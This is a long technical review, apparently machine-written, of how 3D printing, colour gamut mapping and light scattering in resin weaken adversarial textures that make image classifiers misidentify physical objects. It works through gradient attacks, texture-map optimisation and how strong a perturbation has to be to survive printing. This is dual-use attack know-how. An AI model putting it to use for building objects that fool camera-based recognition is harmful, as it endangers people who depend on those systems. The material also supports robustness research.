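# The print-and-replicate gap: how 3D printing and skin-like materials distort adversarial textures on physical objects

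## From a texture file to a photographed object

An adversarial texture is a surface pattern that makes an image-recognition model misidentify the object carrying it. Researchers compute the pattern as an image file, usually against a model whose inner workings they can inspect. To put it on a real object, they print it with a colour 3D printer or on adhesive vinyl, or reproduce it in silicone or another soft material if the object is meant to resemble skin. In the best-known case, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used commercial full-colour 3D printing to make a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

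Manufacturing changes an adversarial texture before a camera records it. A printer cannot produce every colour in the file, the printed material blurs fine detail, and copying the print in a different material alters the colours again. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, uses the term "digital-physical domain gap" for the whole loss between file and photograph, including the effects of weather, viewing angle and camera quality as well as manufacture. The narrower loss from printing a texture or reproducing it in another material seems to have no established name, so this report describes it as the "print-and-replicate gap".

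### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) define the task as finding the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where x is an image that the model f classifies correctly. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Which change is smallest depends on whether size is measured by the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the largest change to any single pixel.

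The search runs on gradients. A classifier converts pixel values into a probability for each class, and a loss function J converts those probabilities into one number, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. In training, software computes how J responds to the model's internal weights and adjusts the weights to bring J down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how J responds to the pixels. The resulting gradient gives, for every colour value in the image, how fast J would rise if that value rose slightly. The attacker then moves the pixels to push J up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

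x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the correct class. Every colour value changes by the same small amount ε, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) repeated this step many times, changing each value by one level out of 255 at each step and limiting the total change to ε. The repeated version produces finer perturbations, which fool the model more often than the single step does as long as they stay digital.

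The 2014 paper's explanation for why such small changes matter is that they add up. An image of 300 by 300 pixels holds 270,000 colour values. If a model's score were a weighted sum of those values, with weights of equal size, then 270,000 nudges in the right directions would move the score about 500 times as far as nudges of the same size in random directions (500 is roughly the square root of 270,000). Real networks are not linear, and Guesmi and colleagues report no consensus on the cause. Still, the weighted sum is useful for thinking about printers. The effect depends on the pattern of increases and decreases across the whole image, and a process can destroy that pattern without changing the average colour of any region.

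### Moving the perturbation onto an object

A 3D model stores its colours in a texture map, a flat image that wraps around the surface like a label around a tin and gives each point a colour. The pixels of this image are called texels. An attacker who perturbs an object's texture controls the texels, but the target model receives a picture of the object from some angle, under some light. The attacker therefore needs a way to propagate the gradient from the picture back to the texture map.

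Athalye and colleagues use simple algebra to get the texture's gradient from the picture's. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, every pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted mix of texels plus a constant, so the picture equals A·x + b, where x is now the texture, A records how much each texel contributes to each pixel, and b is the background. The gradient for the texture is then the gradient for the picture multiplied by the transpose of A, so each texel receives the corrections for the pixels it contributed to, in the same proportions. Texels on the far side of the object receive no corrections in that pose, so the software keeps drawing new poses and averages over them. Later work uses more elaborate renderers that pass gradients in the same way. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 works in this area and counted 15 that attack texture, about twice as many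 as attack the object's shape.

The extra effort makes the attack more robust to changes in viewpoint. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* notes that rotating, resizing or blurring the image defeats most attacks on flat images. *Tex3D* (2026), which targets models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions, reports that flat patches are more sensitive to viewpoint and placement than textures computed for the object itself. However, Athalye and colleagues found that a texture that has to work from every side generally needs a larger perturbation than a flat image does.

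### From the design file to the model's input

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) describes a typical production run. The optimisation produced a coloured 3D mesh, but printing required a texture map, so the researchers "baked" the surface colours into a flat image. They printed 20 objects on a J850 Digital Anatomy, a printer sold for making anatomical models, then placed each one against different backgrounds and slowly circled it with a smartphone camera.

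The texture can be distorted while it is still in the design file. Baking resamples the colours, and where the old and new grids do not line up, a detail one texel wide mixes with its neighbour. The object's size also sets the size of a texel in millimetres, which affects every later step.

Software next converts the file's red, green and blue values into amounts of the printer's few inks or tinted resins. It uses a device profile, which describes how one printer behaves on one material. The software moves colours outside the gamut, the set that this printer can produce on this material, to the gamut's edge. Two colours that differ in the file can become the same ink mixture before printing starts.

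The printed material adds its own errors. Droplets merge, surfaces come out glossier or rougher than planned, and light spreads inside resin before leaving it, which blurs detail and makes colours bleed, as *Scattering-Aware Texture Reproduction For 3D Printing* explains. The same file does not always produce the same object either. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next. Seeing the result in advance would help, but *VisiPrint* (Perroni-Scharf, Faruqi and colleagues, 2026) still describes accurate preview of a printed object as a critical gap in the 3D printing workflow.

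Some objects are then reproduced in silicone. A mould copies a surface's relief but not its colours, so someone has to reapply the texture, with pigment, paint or another print, to a material that reflects and transmits light differently. The colours and the position of the pattern can both differ from the first print. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of an adversarial texture on silicone, so the size of these changes can't yet be stated.

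Lighting multiplies the object's colours, so halving the light also halves the difference between two neighbouring texels at the sensor, but the camera's noise does not fall in proportion. Coloured lamps shift the colours of the whole surface, and highlights on a glossy print can hide the pattern under them.

The camera adds lens blur, noise, automatic white balance and file compression, and, most importantly, its pixels have a finite size. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give an example using flat decals for vehicle roofs. Their decal has 256 texels across 2 metres. At a height where one camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, each pixel is about seven texels wide and covers about fifty in total. The sensor averages these into one colour, losing detail that a better printer could not restore.

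The last stage is the target model, on which the perturbation is tested. Its software may crop and resize the photograph, and it may not be the model that supplied the gradients. This stage can matter more than any earlier one. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues tried one patch on several models that label each pixel of an aerial image. Compared with an unoptimised decal of the same size, the patch raised the failure rate by 0.596 on DeepLabv3-R101 but by only 0.017 on SegFormer-B2. Because results for the same patch can vary this much between models, a low attack success rate alone is weak evidence that the printing went wrong.

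Recent papers disagree about how much of this remains a practical problem. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) credits a recent renderer, built around the physics of optical imaging, with "largely mitigating" the robustness problem. *AdvScene* (2026), from the same month, still lists printing artefacts as a central challenge, alongside viewpoint, lighting, distance and sensor noise. They could both be right if the gains have come mostly from simulating light and lenses better, because a renderer can simulate a camera very well without modelling the printer.

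### Measuring a change of colour

Colour scientists usually compare colours in CIELAB, a colour space with three axes. L* measures lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches the difference a person perceives. Chroma, C* = √(a*² + b*²), is a colour's distance from neutral grey.

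If a texture file specifies a brick red (L* = 50, a* = 48, b* = 36) and the printer produces a dusty brown (L* = 50, a* = 24, b* = 18), lightness and hue are unchanged, but chroma drops from 60 to 30. The straight-line distance between the two colours is 30. The standard measure, Delta E 2000, corrects for several irregularities in colour perception, including people's lower sensitivity to differences among strong colours than among dull ones. Here it divides the chroma difference by about 3, giving 9.9. An equally long step from the dusty brown to a neutral grey has a Delta E 2000 of 20.6. A person comparing two swatches side by side can notice a difference of around 1 or 2.

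A loss of half the chroma is plausible. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on their decal material and scanned it. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 in the scan, and the median Delta E 2000 between requested and reproduced colour was 14.4. These figures come from one printer and one flat material, so they do not carry over to 3D prints.

Delta E 2000 compares two colours at a time. Averaged over an object, it gives a fair idea of whether a person would call the print accurate, but very little information about whether a pattern survived.

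### Expected and observed perturbation

To find out what happened to the pattern, one has to compare differences. Let x be the unmodified texture and x' the adversarial one. The expected perturbation is what the designer added:

d = x' − x

Let P stand for fabrication (ink conversion, printing, and the silicone copy if there is one) and M for measurement, which means photographing or scanning the object, lining the result up with the texture map and expressing it in the same colour units. The observed perturbation is

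d_obs = M(P(x')) − M(P(x))

The second term is the matched clean print, a print of the unmodified texture made with the same printer, material and settings. The print-and-replicate gap is the part of the difference between d and d_obs that comes from P. If M is a casual snapshot, the lighting and camera also contribute to that difference.

Comparing the adversarial print only with its own file, without a clean print, can rank printers in the wrong order. Suppose a grey texture has the value 120 everywhere, and the perturbation makes alternate texels 128 and 112, so that d is plus or minus 8. One printer makes everything 20 levels too dark. The adversarial print measures 108 and 92 and the clean print measures 100, so d_obs is still plus or minus 8 and the perturbation is intact, even though the print looks wrong. A second printer gets the average exactly right but blurs neighbouring texels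 together. Its adversarial and clean prints both measure 120 throughout, so d_obs is zero and the perturbation is lost, even though the adversarial print looks perfect from a normal distance.

Wang and colleagues use a related formula, in which manufacturing and re-sampling act on the perturbation alone before it is added to the image. This is convenient, but printers print whole textures, so the effect of a small change depends on the colour beneath it. For example, a little extra red shows up on grey but may disappear on a red already at the printer's limit. Taking the difference between two complete prints accounts for this dependence.

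The subtraction has practical weaknesses. Some of the difference between two prints is ordinary variation that would also appear between two prints of the same file. Alignment is also difficult. *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer* wrapped model cars in printed camouflage and photographed them, but slight shaking kept the pixels from matching one to one, and it reported detector scores instead.

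Experiments with sheets of paper provide good evidence that real perturbations behave like the blurred grey texture. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a phone. They then measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stopped working. For a subtle iterative attack at ε = 16, the model recognised 79.4% of the clean images in digital form and 71.1% in the photographs, so the prints were decent likenesses. Recognition of the adversarial images rose from 1.0% to 60.0%. The destruction rate was 72.2%, compared with 12.5% for the cruder single-step method at the same ε.

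They then applied simple distortions digitally to see which ones undid the adversarial effect. Changing brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from two of the methods and fewer than 20% from the most subtle one. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the images from the iterative methods. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, also about flat prints, concludes that the perturbation has to be stronger from the start, which also makes it easier for a person to notice.

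## Which colours a 3D printer can reproduce

A printer's gamut, the range of colours it can produce, limits how much of a perturbation remains when file colours are converted to ink or resin. Within the gamut, colour accuracy depends mostly on how well someone has measured the printer's output.

### How the machines make colour

Stratasys's J series and Mimaki's 3DUJ series printers use material jetting, in which inkjet-style heads deposit droplets of liquid resin and ultraviolet light hardens each layer before the next is added. The University of Technology Sydney loads its Stratasys J750 with cyan, magenta, yellow, black, white and clear resin, plus a flexible resin and a soluble material that supports overhanging parts during printing. White resin is needed because there is no white paper to supply the colour, as there is in office printing. Clear resin makes parts of the object transparent.

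Other processes put colour on a separate base material. In *Preliminary colour characterisation of a Stratasys J750 digital anatomy printer*, Badar, Vandi and colleagues (2023) list machines that jet ink onto powder and others that print on stacked sheets of paper. In material jetting, the object is made of the coloured resin itself, which gives it a fine, glossy but translucent surface. Powder and paper systems also have an advantage for colour because they can combine up to three inks at one spot, whereas a jetting printer puts exactly one resin in each voxel, the smallest volume it can address (Brunton, Arikan and Urban, 2015, *Pushing the Limits of 3D Color Printing*).

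Filament printers melt a plastic thread and lay it down in lines, usually in one colour at a time. They can imitate intermediate colours by alternating two filaments. *Functionally Grading the Slicing Process by Compiling Design Intent into Slicer Projects* (2026) describes this technique's move from research software into slicers, the programs that turn 3D models into printer instructions. Two 2026 examples are Prusa ColorMix and Orca Full-Spectrum. A line of filament is typically about 0.4 millimetres wide, roughly ten times the spacing of resin droplets, so these tools suit broad areas of colour better than fine adversarial textures.

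### Halftoning in three dimensions

A jetting printer that puts one resin in each voxel makes pale blue by scattering cyan voxels among white ones, which the eye blends from far enough away. This is called halftoning, and Brunton and colleagues do it by error diffusion. Suppose an area should be 30% cyan. The software goes through the voxels in order and rounds the first one down from 0.3 to 0, which is white. It then adds the missing 0.3 to neighbouring voxels it hasn't reached yet. If the next voxel receives all of it, its value rises to 0.6, so the software rounds it up to 1, which is cyan, and subtracts the extra 0.4 from later neighbours. Over the whole area, about three voxels in ten end up cyan.

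One layer of dots is enough to reproduce colour on paper, but in translucent resin light travels up to a few millimetres below the surface, so the colour also depends on the voxels underneath. Brunton and colleagues found that colouring only the surface gave very low contrast. They therefore copied the surface colours into 12 layers, filled everything deeper with white, and halftoned each layer separately. Repeating the same dots in every layer would have lined them up into columns, which look larger and darker than single dots.

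Halftoning also makes a printer's colour detail coarser than its droplets. Each droplet can only have one of the loaded colours, so intermediate shades need many droplets. *Multi Material Colour printer*, a page from the National University of Singapore, gives the J750 a minimum layer thickness of 14 micrometres, but that is the vertical spacing. At 600 dots per inch, neighbouring dots within a layer are 42 micrometres apart. A perturbation of 8 levels out of 255 is a change of about 3%, so if ink coverage is proportional to the file value, the printer has to change one dot in 32. On a single layer, 32 dots fill a square about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A perturbation half as strong needs twice the area.

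Deeper layers add more dots, but the resin above blurs them. A black line on white can be much finer than a detail that needs intermediate shades. Subtle perturbations need those shades, so they are at a disadvantage even before the resin scatters any light.

The method also relies on human eyesight. Brunton and colleagues asked 30 people to match the graininess of two prints to digital images with added noise. On average, they chose a noise level of about 1 Delta E 2000 unit for a smooth texture and 2 for a patchwork. A camera close to the object may record the dots more clearly than a person sees them, which would add noise to the perturbation in the target model's input.

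### Colours outside the gamut

The gamut depends on the resins and on the software that arranges them. Brunton and colleagues used an Objet500 Connex3, which had room for only three ordinary resins, so they dyed the support material yellow and used no black. A solid 3-centimetre cube of mixed cyan, magenta and yellow measured a lightness of L* = 31.55. The printer could make nothing much darker, so two dark greys at L* = 10 and L* = 20 would have come out the same. The gamut grew as they increased the number of coloured layers from 3 to 18, but at 18 layers the darkest colour measured L* = 32.14, close to the solid cube, so more layers would have added little.

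Manufacturers prefer to describe a printer's colour range by the number of colours it can print. Machinery's *Stratasys J750 offers colour, multi-material parts in a single print* lists more than 360,000 shades for the J750, and Mimaki's *Photorealistic Color Accuracy* claims more than 10 million colours for the 3DUJ-553. Neither number shows where the gamut ends or whether the printer delivers the shade requested. A reseller's page, Ball & Doggett's *Mimaki 3DUJ-553 3D Printer*, is a little more useful because it lists the same machine's coverage as 84% of the Fogra 39L gamut and 90% of SWOP, two reference standards for commercial printing on paper. However, these percentages come from a seller and don't identify which colours are missing.

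Software can handle colours outside the printer's gamut by clipping, which moves only those colours to the gamut's edge, or by scaling, which compresses all the colours until the most extreme one fits. Suppose a printer can reach a chroma of at most 45. At one point on the object, the clean texture has a chroma of 52 and the adversarial texture has 60, with the same hue and lightness. With clipping, both print at 45 and the difference of 8 disappears. Scaling every chroma by 0.75 makes them print at 39 and 45, which keeps a difference of 6.

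Scaling has a cost elsewhere on the object, as two duller pairs of colours show:

| Chroma requested (clean, adversarial) | After clipping | Difference left | After scaling by 0.75 | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 60 | 45, 45 | 0 | 39, 45 | 6 |
| 40, 48 | 40, 45 | 5 | 30, 36 | 6 |
| 30, 38 | 30, 38 | 8 | 22.5, 28.5 | 6 |

These values are assumed, but the trade-off is general. Clipping leaves the perturbation unchanged on dull surfaces but can erase it on vivid ones, while scaling weakens it everywhere. The scaling factor depends on the most vivid colour in the texture. If a few texels had a chroma of 90, the factor would fall to 0.5, and only 4 of the perturbation's 8 units would remain across the entire texture. As a compromise, practical software often compresses colours more strongly near the gamut's edge.

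The attacker may never open the menu that contains this choice. Badar and colleagues name a "relative colourimetric" profile among those built into the J750's software, and such profiles normally clip colours the printer cannot reproduce.

### Characterising a printer

Colour scientists correct a printer through a procedure called characterisation. They print a chart of patches with known ink amounts and measure the colour of each one. From these measurements they fit a forward model F, which predicts the colour that any ink mixture u will produce. To invert the model, software searches for the mixture that brings F(u) as close as possible to a requested colour t. They store the result in a file called an International Color Consortium (ICC) profile.

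Brunton and colleagues printed 512 patches, one for every combination of eight levels each of cyan, magenta and yellow, and interpolated between them. Standard instruments read translucent resin as too dark because some of the light exits outside the small area they view, so the team measured the patches with a calibrated camera and diffuse lighting. To test the resulting colour profile, they printed the 24 colours of a standard colour checker as flat patches. The median colour difference (Delta E 2000) was 2.2 and the largest was 6.1.

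Those are good results, but the team first moved the 24 colours into the gamut and then measured the errors against these adjusted colours. The figures therefore show how well the model predicts the printer's output, but exclude any colour change caused by the gamut mapping.

The profile's inversion works for reachable colours because some ink mixture produces them. Suppose an uncorrected printer delivers 80% of the requested chroma, up to a limit of 45. A request for 30 would print as 24, so the profile sends 37.5 to get 30. A request for 52 would require sending 65, but the printer can't exceed a chroma of 45, so requests for 52 and 60 both produce the same ink mixture. Once two textures have identical ink values, no later correction can separate them, and a chart with more patches would only locate the limit more precisely.

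Charts also grow quickly as resins are added. Covering every combination of five resins at eight levels each would take 32,768 patches. *Scattering-Aware Texture Reproduction For 3D Printing* calls this kind of data-driven approach impractical for translucent printing with many materials. It instead measures how each resin absorbs and scatters light, using samples 0.5 and 1 millimetre thick, and calculates the colours of mixtures from these measurements.

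Another option is to chart only the colours that the job needs. In a doctoral thesis, He (2023) printed a chart of skin colours to build a profile for a 3D printer. *Colour quality of facial prostheses in additive manufacturing* describes a similar approach that optimises profiles for skin samples and compares the finished prostheses with measurements of real Caucasian and Chinese skin. An attacker could chart the colours in the clean and adversarial textures. This would make colours within the printer's gamut more accurate but would not enlarge the gamut.

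A profile also aims to match colours as human eyes see them under one kind of light. Brunton and colleagues calculated how far their resins' colours would shift between simulated daylight and a fluorescent lamp, after allowing for the eye's adaptation. Cyan shifted by 4.65 Delta E 2000 units, magenta by 3.24 and yellow by 5.28, but white by only 0.59. Because the resins shift by different amounts, changing the lamp can alter the differences between neighbouring colours and so distort the perturbation. A phone camera can introduce a similar mismatch because its sensors respond to light differently from the eye.

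Researchers disagree somewhat about how far profiles made this way apply to 3D objects. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate and Computational*, a review of colour 3D printing, consider the standard method from paper printing ineffective for these objects, partly because they must first be sliced into layers and because standard instruments fail on curved surfaces. Brunton and colleagues report low errors, but only for flat patches, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

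### Errors on named printers

Badar and colleagues made the most detailed measurements for a machine used in this area. They tested the J750 Digital Anatomy, which belongs to the same product line as the J850 used for the 20 adversarial objects described earlier. They printed 33 small blocks in different colours and measured five faces of each with a handheld sensor.

The published errors range from 2.1 to 9.5, but they would be larger under the standard Delta E 2000 formula. The paper's formula gives lightness less weight and raises the result to the power of 0.55, following research on how people judge colour differences between 3D-printed objects. The exponent shrinks large errors far more than small ones. For example, one white block measured L* = 87.8 against a requested 100. The paper reports an error of 2.8, but standard Delta E 2000 gives about 7.8.

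Without the exponent, the errors range from roughly 4 to 60 overall. They range from about 4 to 21 for blacks, whites and greys, and from about 9 to 24 for colours specified as red, green and blue values. Colours specified directly as resin percentages had the largest errors. Many of the requested colours were as vivid as the file format allows, so these errors include the effect of the gamut and are not comparable with the median of 2.2 on the Connex3.

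He also adjusted Delta E 2000 for 3D objects, again by reducing the weight of lightness. Such adjustments make sense for predicting what a person will notice, but less so for adversarial textures, because there is no reason to expect a recognition model to tolerate lightness errors as people do.

Badar and colleagues traced some of the largest errors to the material inside the printed blocks. The first batch had a core of translucent support material starting 2.5 millimetres below the surface. When they reprinted ten of the colours with a white core, all ten were more accurate. Yellow improved by 4.9 points on the compressed scale, while white, which is opaque, improved by 0.2. Two objects with identical textures can therefore differ in colour if their cores are printed in different materials.

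Mixing 30% black resin into cyan, magenta or yellow produced blocks with a lightness (L*) below 17 in the first batch, much darker than the printing software's preview. Badar and colleagues advise against adding black by hand. On the J750, colours entered as red, green and blue values were more accurate on average than those entered as resin percentages. An earlier study they cite found the opposite on an HP Jet Fusion 580, a powder printer, so this result may not apply to other machines.

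They also cite a test of the smaller Stratasys J55, in which most samples differed from the requested colour enough for an inexperienced observer to notice. There seem to be no independent measurements of the J850 or the Mimaki 3DUJ series. Yuan and colleagues complain that the field has no standard test charts or viewing conditions, so it is difficult to rank printers even by their published figures.

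### Surface angle, finish and batch

The direction a face pointed during printing had only a small effect on the J750's colour error. On the compressed scale, the top faces averaged an error of 5.17 and the other four between 5.31 and 5.37. The difference was statistically significant, but Badar and colleagues doubt that it matters for most uses. Their sensor viewed each face from the same relative position, so the test didn't measure the effect of tilting the finished object towards or away from a camera.

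Tilting a printed surface changes how much light it reflects to the viewer and can also change its colour. *An Appearance Reproduction Framework for Printed 3D Surfaces* (2023) predicts the colour of a sloping surface from the measured colour of a flat one, using a function that describes how much of the light arriving from one direction a material reflects in another. The method is for relief prints, which have raised surfaces on a flat base. A complete object would be harder.

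Brunton and colleagues found that sharply convex areas could darken and that fine detail in sharp hollows could spread. These effects appear when the radius of a curve approaches the depth to which light penetrates the resin. They were strongest in small prints, for example on the nose of a head 5 centimetres tall. They should be weaker on a life-size head, which has gentler curves.

Finishing changes the surface after the colours are in place. On the J750, support material covered every face except the top, and Badar and colleagues removed it with a water jet. The sides were rougher than the top and bottom, with visible layer lines, and they suspect that residue in the rough areas affected their readings. Perroni-Scharf and colleagues cite research showing that gloss alters perceived colour and that people consistently notice highlights along layer lines. Finishing can also improve colour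 accuracy, as some treatments did in a study of the ProJet 680 Pro, a powder printer. If the clean and adversarial prints receive the same treatment, much of its effect should cancel when one is subtracted from the other, but identical treatment is harder to guarantee with hand polishing.

There is much less evidence on repeatability than on accuracy. Measuring repeatability would require printing the same file several times, preferably on different days and with different batches of resin, and calculating how much the colours vary. Badar and colleagues printed two batches but changed the core material between them, so any differences cannot be attributed to ordinary variation alone. They found stray colour marks on some blocks in both batches, even after rearranging the blocks on the tray, and suspected residue from soft resins that had passed through the same print heads.

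The handheld sensor is precise enough to measure how colour varies between duplicate prints, but the duplicates still have to be printed. Its manufacturer gives its repeatability as 0.1 Delta E, far below the errors that Badar and colleagues measured. Athalye and colleagues noticed that colour accuracy varied between their prints, but without measurements of duplicates, attackers who simulate random colour errors during optimisation have to guess how large those errors should be.

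### Previewing a print

VisiPrint, the preview tool from Perroni-Scharf and colleagues, is mainly for filament printing. The user supplies a screenshot of the sliced model and a photograph of the material, and an image-generating model combines the shape and layer lines from the screenshot with the colour and sheen from the photograph. Fifteen participants rated pictures of a silver boat and a clear whistle while holding the printed objects, and judged VisiPrint's previews about as faithful as photographs.

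Both objects were a single colour, however. The team's automated comparison used CLIP similarity, which measures how similar two images are in overall content. They chose it partly because it tolerates changes in lighting and orientation, but a fine perturbation could vanish without changing the score much. VisiPrint corrects colour by matching the mean and variance of the material photograph, which cannot restore a particular pattern. The researchers say that the approach extends to resin, but their tests do not show whether it could predict how printing would change an adversarial texture.

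An ICC profile is a more direct check. A Mimaki brochure says designers can load the 3DUJ-553's profile into Photoshop to preview the printed colours. An attacker could convert the clean and adversarial textures with the same profile and subtract one from the other. Wherever the difference is zero, the printer can't reproduce the perturbation with those settings. Any difference that remains could still be lost to blur, surface effects and print-to-print variation, which the profile leaves out.

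## How light spreading inside printed resin blurs fine patterns

A printer can reproduce every colour in a texture correctly and still lose the adversarial perturbation, because light spreads sideways inside the resin. In this process, called subsurface scattering, light enters through one colour, scatters beneath the surface and leaves through another, which mixes neighbouring colours. Broad areas of colour change little, but a pattern that alternates every fraction of a millimetre can disappear.

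### Why "opaque" resins let light through

Stratasys sells the J750's standard coloured resins as Vero Opaque. Elek, Sumin and colleagues (2017) measured how light travels through them for *Scattering-Aware Texture Reproduction For 3D Printing*, and labelled them "not actually opaque!" in their conference slides. Some translucency is useful because it helps halftoned droplets blend into intermediate shades.

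For light of a given colour, a resin's absorption coefficient, σa, is the rate per millimetre at which it absorbs the light, and its scattering coefficient, σs, is the rate per millimetre at which it deflects the light in a new direction. Their sum, σt, is the combined rate. The mean free path, 1/σt, is the average distance that light travels before it is absorbed or deflected.

The values below are converted from measurements by Elek and colleagues. Each cell gives the mean free path, then the share of collisions in which the resin absorbs the light.

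| Resin | Red light | Green light | Blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan | 0.11 mm, 95% | 0.22 mm, 30% | 0.13 mm, 2% |
| Magenta | 0.40 mm, 2% | 0.33 mm, 90% | 0.10 mm, 10% |
| Yellow | 0.44 mm, 0.3% | 0.27 mm, 0.5% | 0.05 mm, 85% |
| Black | 0.20 mm, 65% | 0.18 mm, 65% | 0.15 mm, 65% |
| White | 0.17 mm, 0.09% | 0.11 mm, 0.03% | 0.04 mm, 0.1% |

The team got these numbers by laying thin slices of each resin over a sharp edge between black and white and photographing how blurred the edge looked. They then searched about 34,000 simulated edges for the closest match. This method fails when a resin absorbs nearly all the light, so they estimated three of the values (red light in cyan resin, green in magenta and blue in yellow) from a printed colour chart.

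The figures in the table explain why colours blur where a cyan stripe meets a white area. Red light in the white resin collides every 0.17 millimetres but is absorbed only about once in 1,100 collisions, so it can travel a long way. If it enters the cyan, the next collision will almost certainly absorb it. The white next to the stripe therefore returns too little red light and looks slightly cyan. The cyan also looks paler, because some red light from the white resin underneath passes through it. A layer of cyan droplets is only 0.027 millimetres thick on this printer, so about 78% of red light crosses one layer without a collision, and 9% crosses ten.

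Diffusion theory, the usual approximation for light that has scattered many times, gives an idea of how far the light can drift. In a thick block, the light fades by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance of

1 / √(3σa(σa + (1 − g)σs))

where g describes how strongly the material scatters light forwards. The team found that g = 0.4 fitted their resins best. For red light in white resin, σa is 0.0054 and σs is 5.995, which gives a distance of about 4 millimetres. The same calculation gives 5 millimetres for green and 1 for blue. These are rough figures, since they depend on absorption rates too small to measure precisely, but they are consistent with a simpler test. When the team shone a white LED through their prints in a dark room, the light penetrated up to 10 millimetres.

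### How much contrast a pattern keeps

When a very narrow beam hits the print, light comes back out over a small patch around the point where the beam hits. The point spread function describes how the brightness of this patch falls with distance from its centre. If the function were the same everywhere, the print would look like the design with every point replaced by a copy of the patch.

Suppose the patch has a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, profile with a width (standard deviation) of s. Suppose also that the design consists of smooth stripes with a period of p, the distance from the middle of one dark stripe to the middle of the next. Blurring leaves the period and the average brightness unchanged, but the stripes keep only this fraction of their contrast:

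exp(−2π²s²/p²)

This is the Fourier transform of the Gaussian at a frequency of 1/p. The middle column of the table uses an assumed width of 0.3 millimetres. The last column adds an assumed long tail by giving 30% of the light a Gaussian with a width of 2 millimetres.

| Period of the stripes | Contrast kept, single Gaussian | Contrast kept, with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
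| 1 mm | 17% | 12% |
| 2 mm | 64% | 45% |
| 4 mm | 89% | 63% |
| 8 mm | 97% | 77% |

The finest pattern that a texture map can hold alternates from one texel to the next, so its period is two texels. If 1,024 texels wrap around an object 30 centimetres in circumference, that period is 0.59 millimetres. Under the single Gaussian, the pattern keeps 0.6% of its contrast, and a perturbation of plus or minus 8 levels shrinks to about a twentieth of one level. (Scattering acts on light intensity, whereas file values follow a curve, but for such small changes the two are nearly proportional.)

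The width of the blur is fixed in millimetres, so patterns lose less contrast when the object is printed larger. Doubling the object's size doubles every period and divides the exponent by four, so stripes that kept 17% of their contrast at the original size would keep 64%.

Whether the resin is the main cause of lost detail also depends on how much detail reaches the target model. Suppose the object fills an input image 224 pixels wide. If the object is 10 centimetres across, each pixel covers 0.45 millimetres, and the finest stripes the image can show have a period of about 0.9 millimetres. The resin removes 89% of their contrast. If the object is a metre across, the finest visible stripes have a period of about 9 millimetres and lose only 2% of their contrast, or about 20% with the long tail. Resin blur should therefore matter most for small objects photographed at close range, since the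 camera loses most of the affected detail anyway when large objects are seen from far away.

Real profiles have long tails. Elek and colleagues found that light spreads so widely in these resins that a simulation can't ignore everything beyond a certain distance. The tails make it harder for an attacker to avoid the blur by using only coarse patterns. In the table, stripes 4 millimetres apart keep almost all their contrast under the single Gaussian, but adding the tail removes another quarter of it.

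The spread also depends on colour, with blue light travelling a much shorter distance in white resin than red or green light. A yellow pattern on white absorbs blue light, so it should stay sharper than a cyan pattern, which absorbs red. Black stripes on white should pick up faint coloured edges because the colours spread by different distances.

The point spread function also varies across the object, although the formula treats it as the same everywhere. Light spreads widely under a white area and hardly at all in a black one, and near a boundary it spreads further on one side than on the other. An adversarial texture uses different resins from the clean texture at many points, so it changes the blur as well as the colours. The formula is a reasonable guide to which patterns could be lost to blurring, but it can't predict the observed perturbation.

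### The white core and thin walls

The white resin under the coloured layers reflects light back towards the surface. Elek and colleagues compared the same pattern with colour 0.5, 1 and 2 millimetres deep over white. Deeper colour made the pattern darker and more saturated, but more of it bled into the white areas. The same trade-off applies to the larger gamut that Brunton and colleagues obtained by adding coloured layers. The J750's software usually keeps the colour less than a millimetre deep, and a user who increases the depth to get stronger colours may blur the perturbation further.

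Much of the light's sideways movement happens in the core, so a core of another material would change how far the light spreads. White resin absorbs so little light that light can scatter thousands of times inside it and still contribute to the surface colour. Badar and colleagues compared two cores using only uniform blocks, so their results don't show how the core affects fine detail.

Thin walls cause a different problem because light also enters through the back. Sumin, Rittig and colleagues (2019) found in *Geometry-Aware Scattering Compensation for 3D Printing* that this affects parts thinner than about 3 millimetres. They printed and simulated slabs with a different picture on each side, one of them Van Gogh's painting of his bedroom. At a thickness of 0.5 millimetres, a window from one picture showed through on the other side and a pillow turned greenish. The effect was weaker at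 1 millimetre and almost gone at 2.5 millimetres.

The team also photographed 0.5-millimetre slabs lying across a black and white edge, and the edge showed through. The colour of whatever lies behind a thin printed mask or spectacle frame could therefore become part of its texture. Comparing an adversarial print with its matched clean print would cancel this effect only if both had the same background.

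### Rearranging the resin to reduce the blur

Exaggerating the pattern before printing can give it the right strength after blurring, but only within limits. Stripes that keep 17% of their contrast need a perturbation of plus or minus 47 levels to come out at plus or minus 8, which is possible on a mid-grey surface. The 0.59-millimetre pattern from the earlier example would need about 1,400 levels, but the file has only 256.

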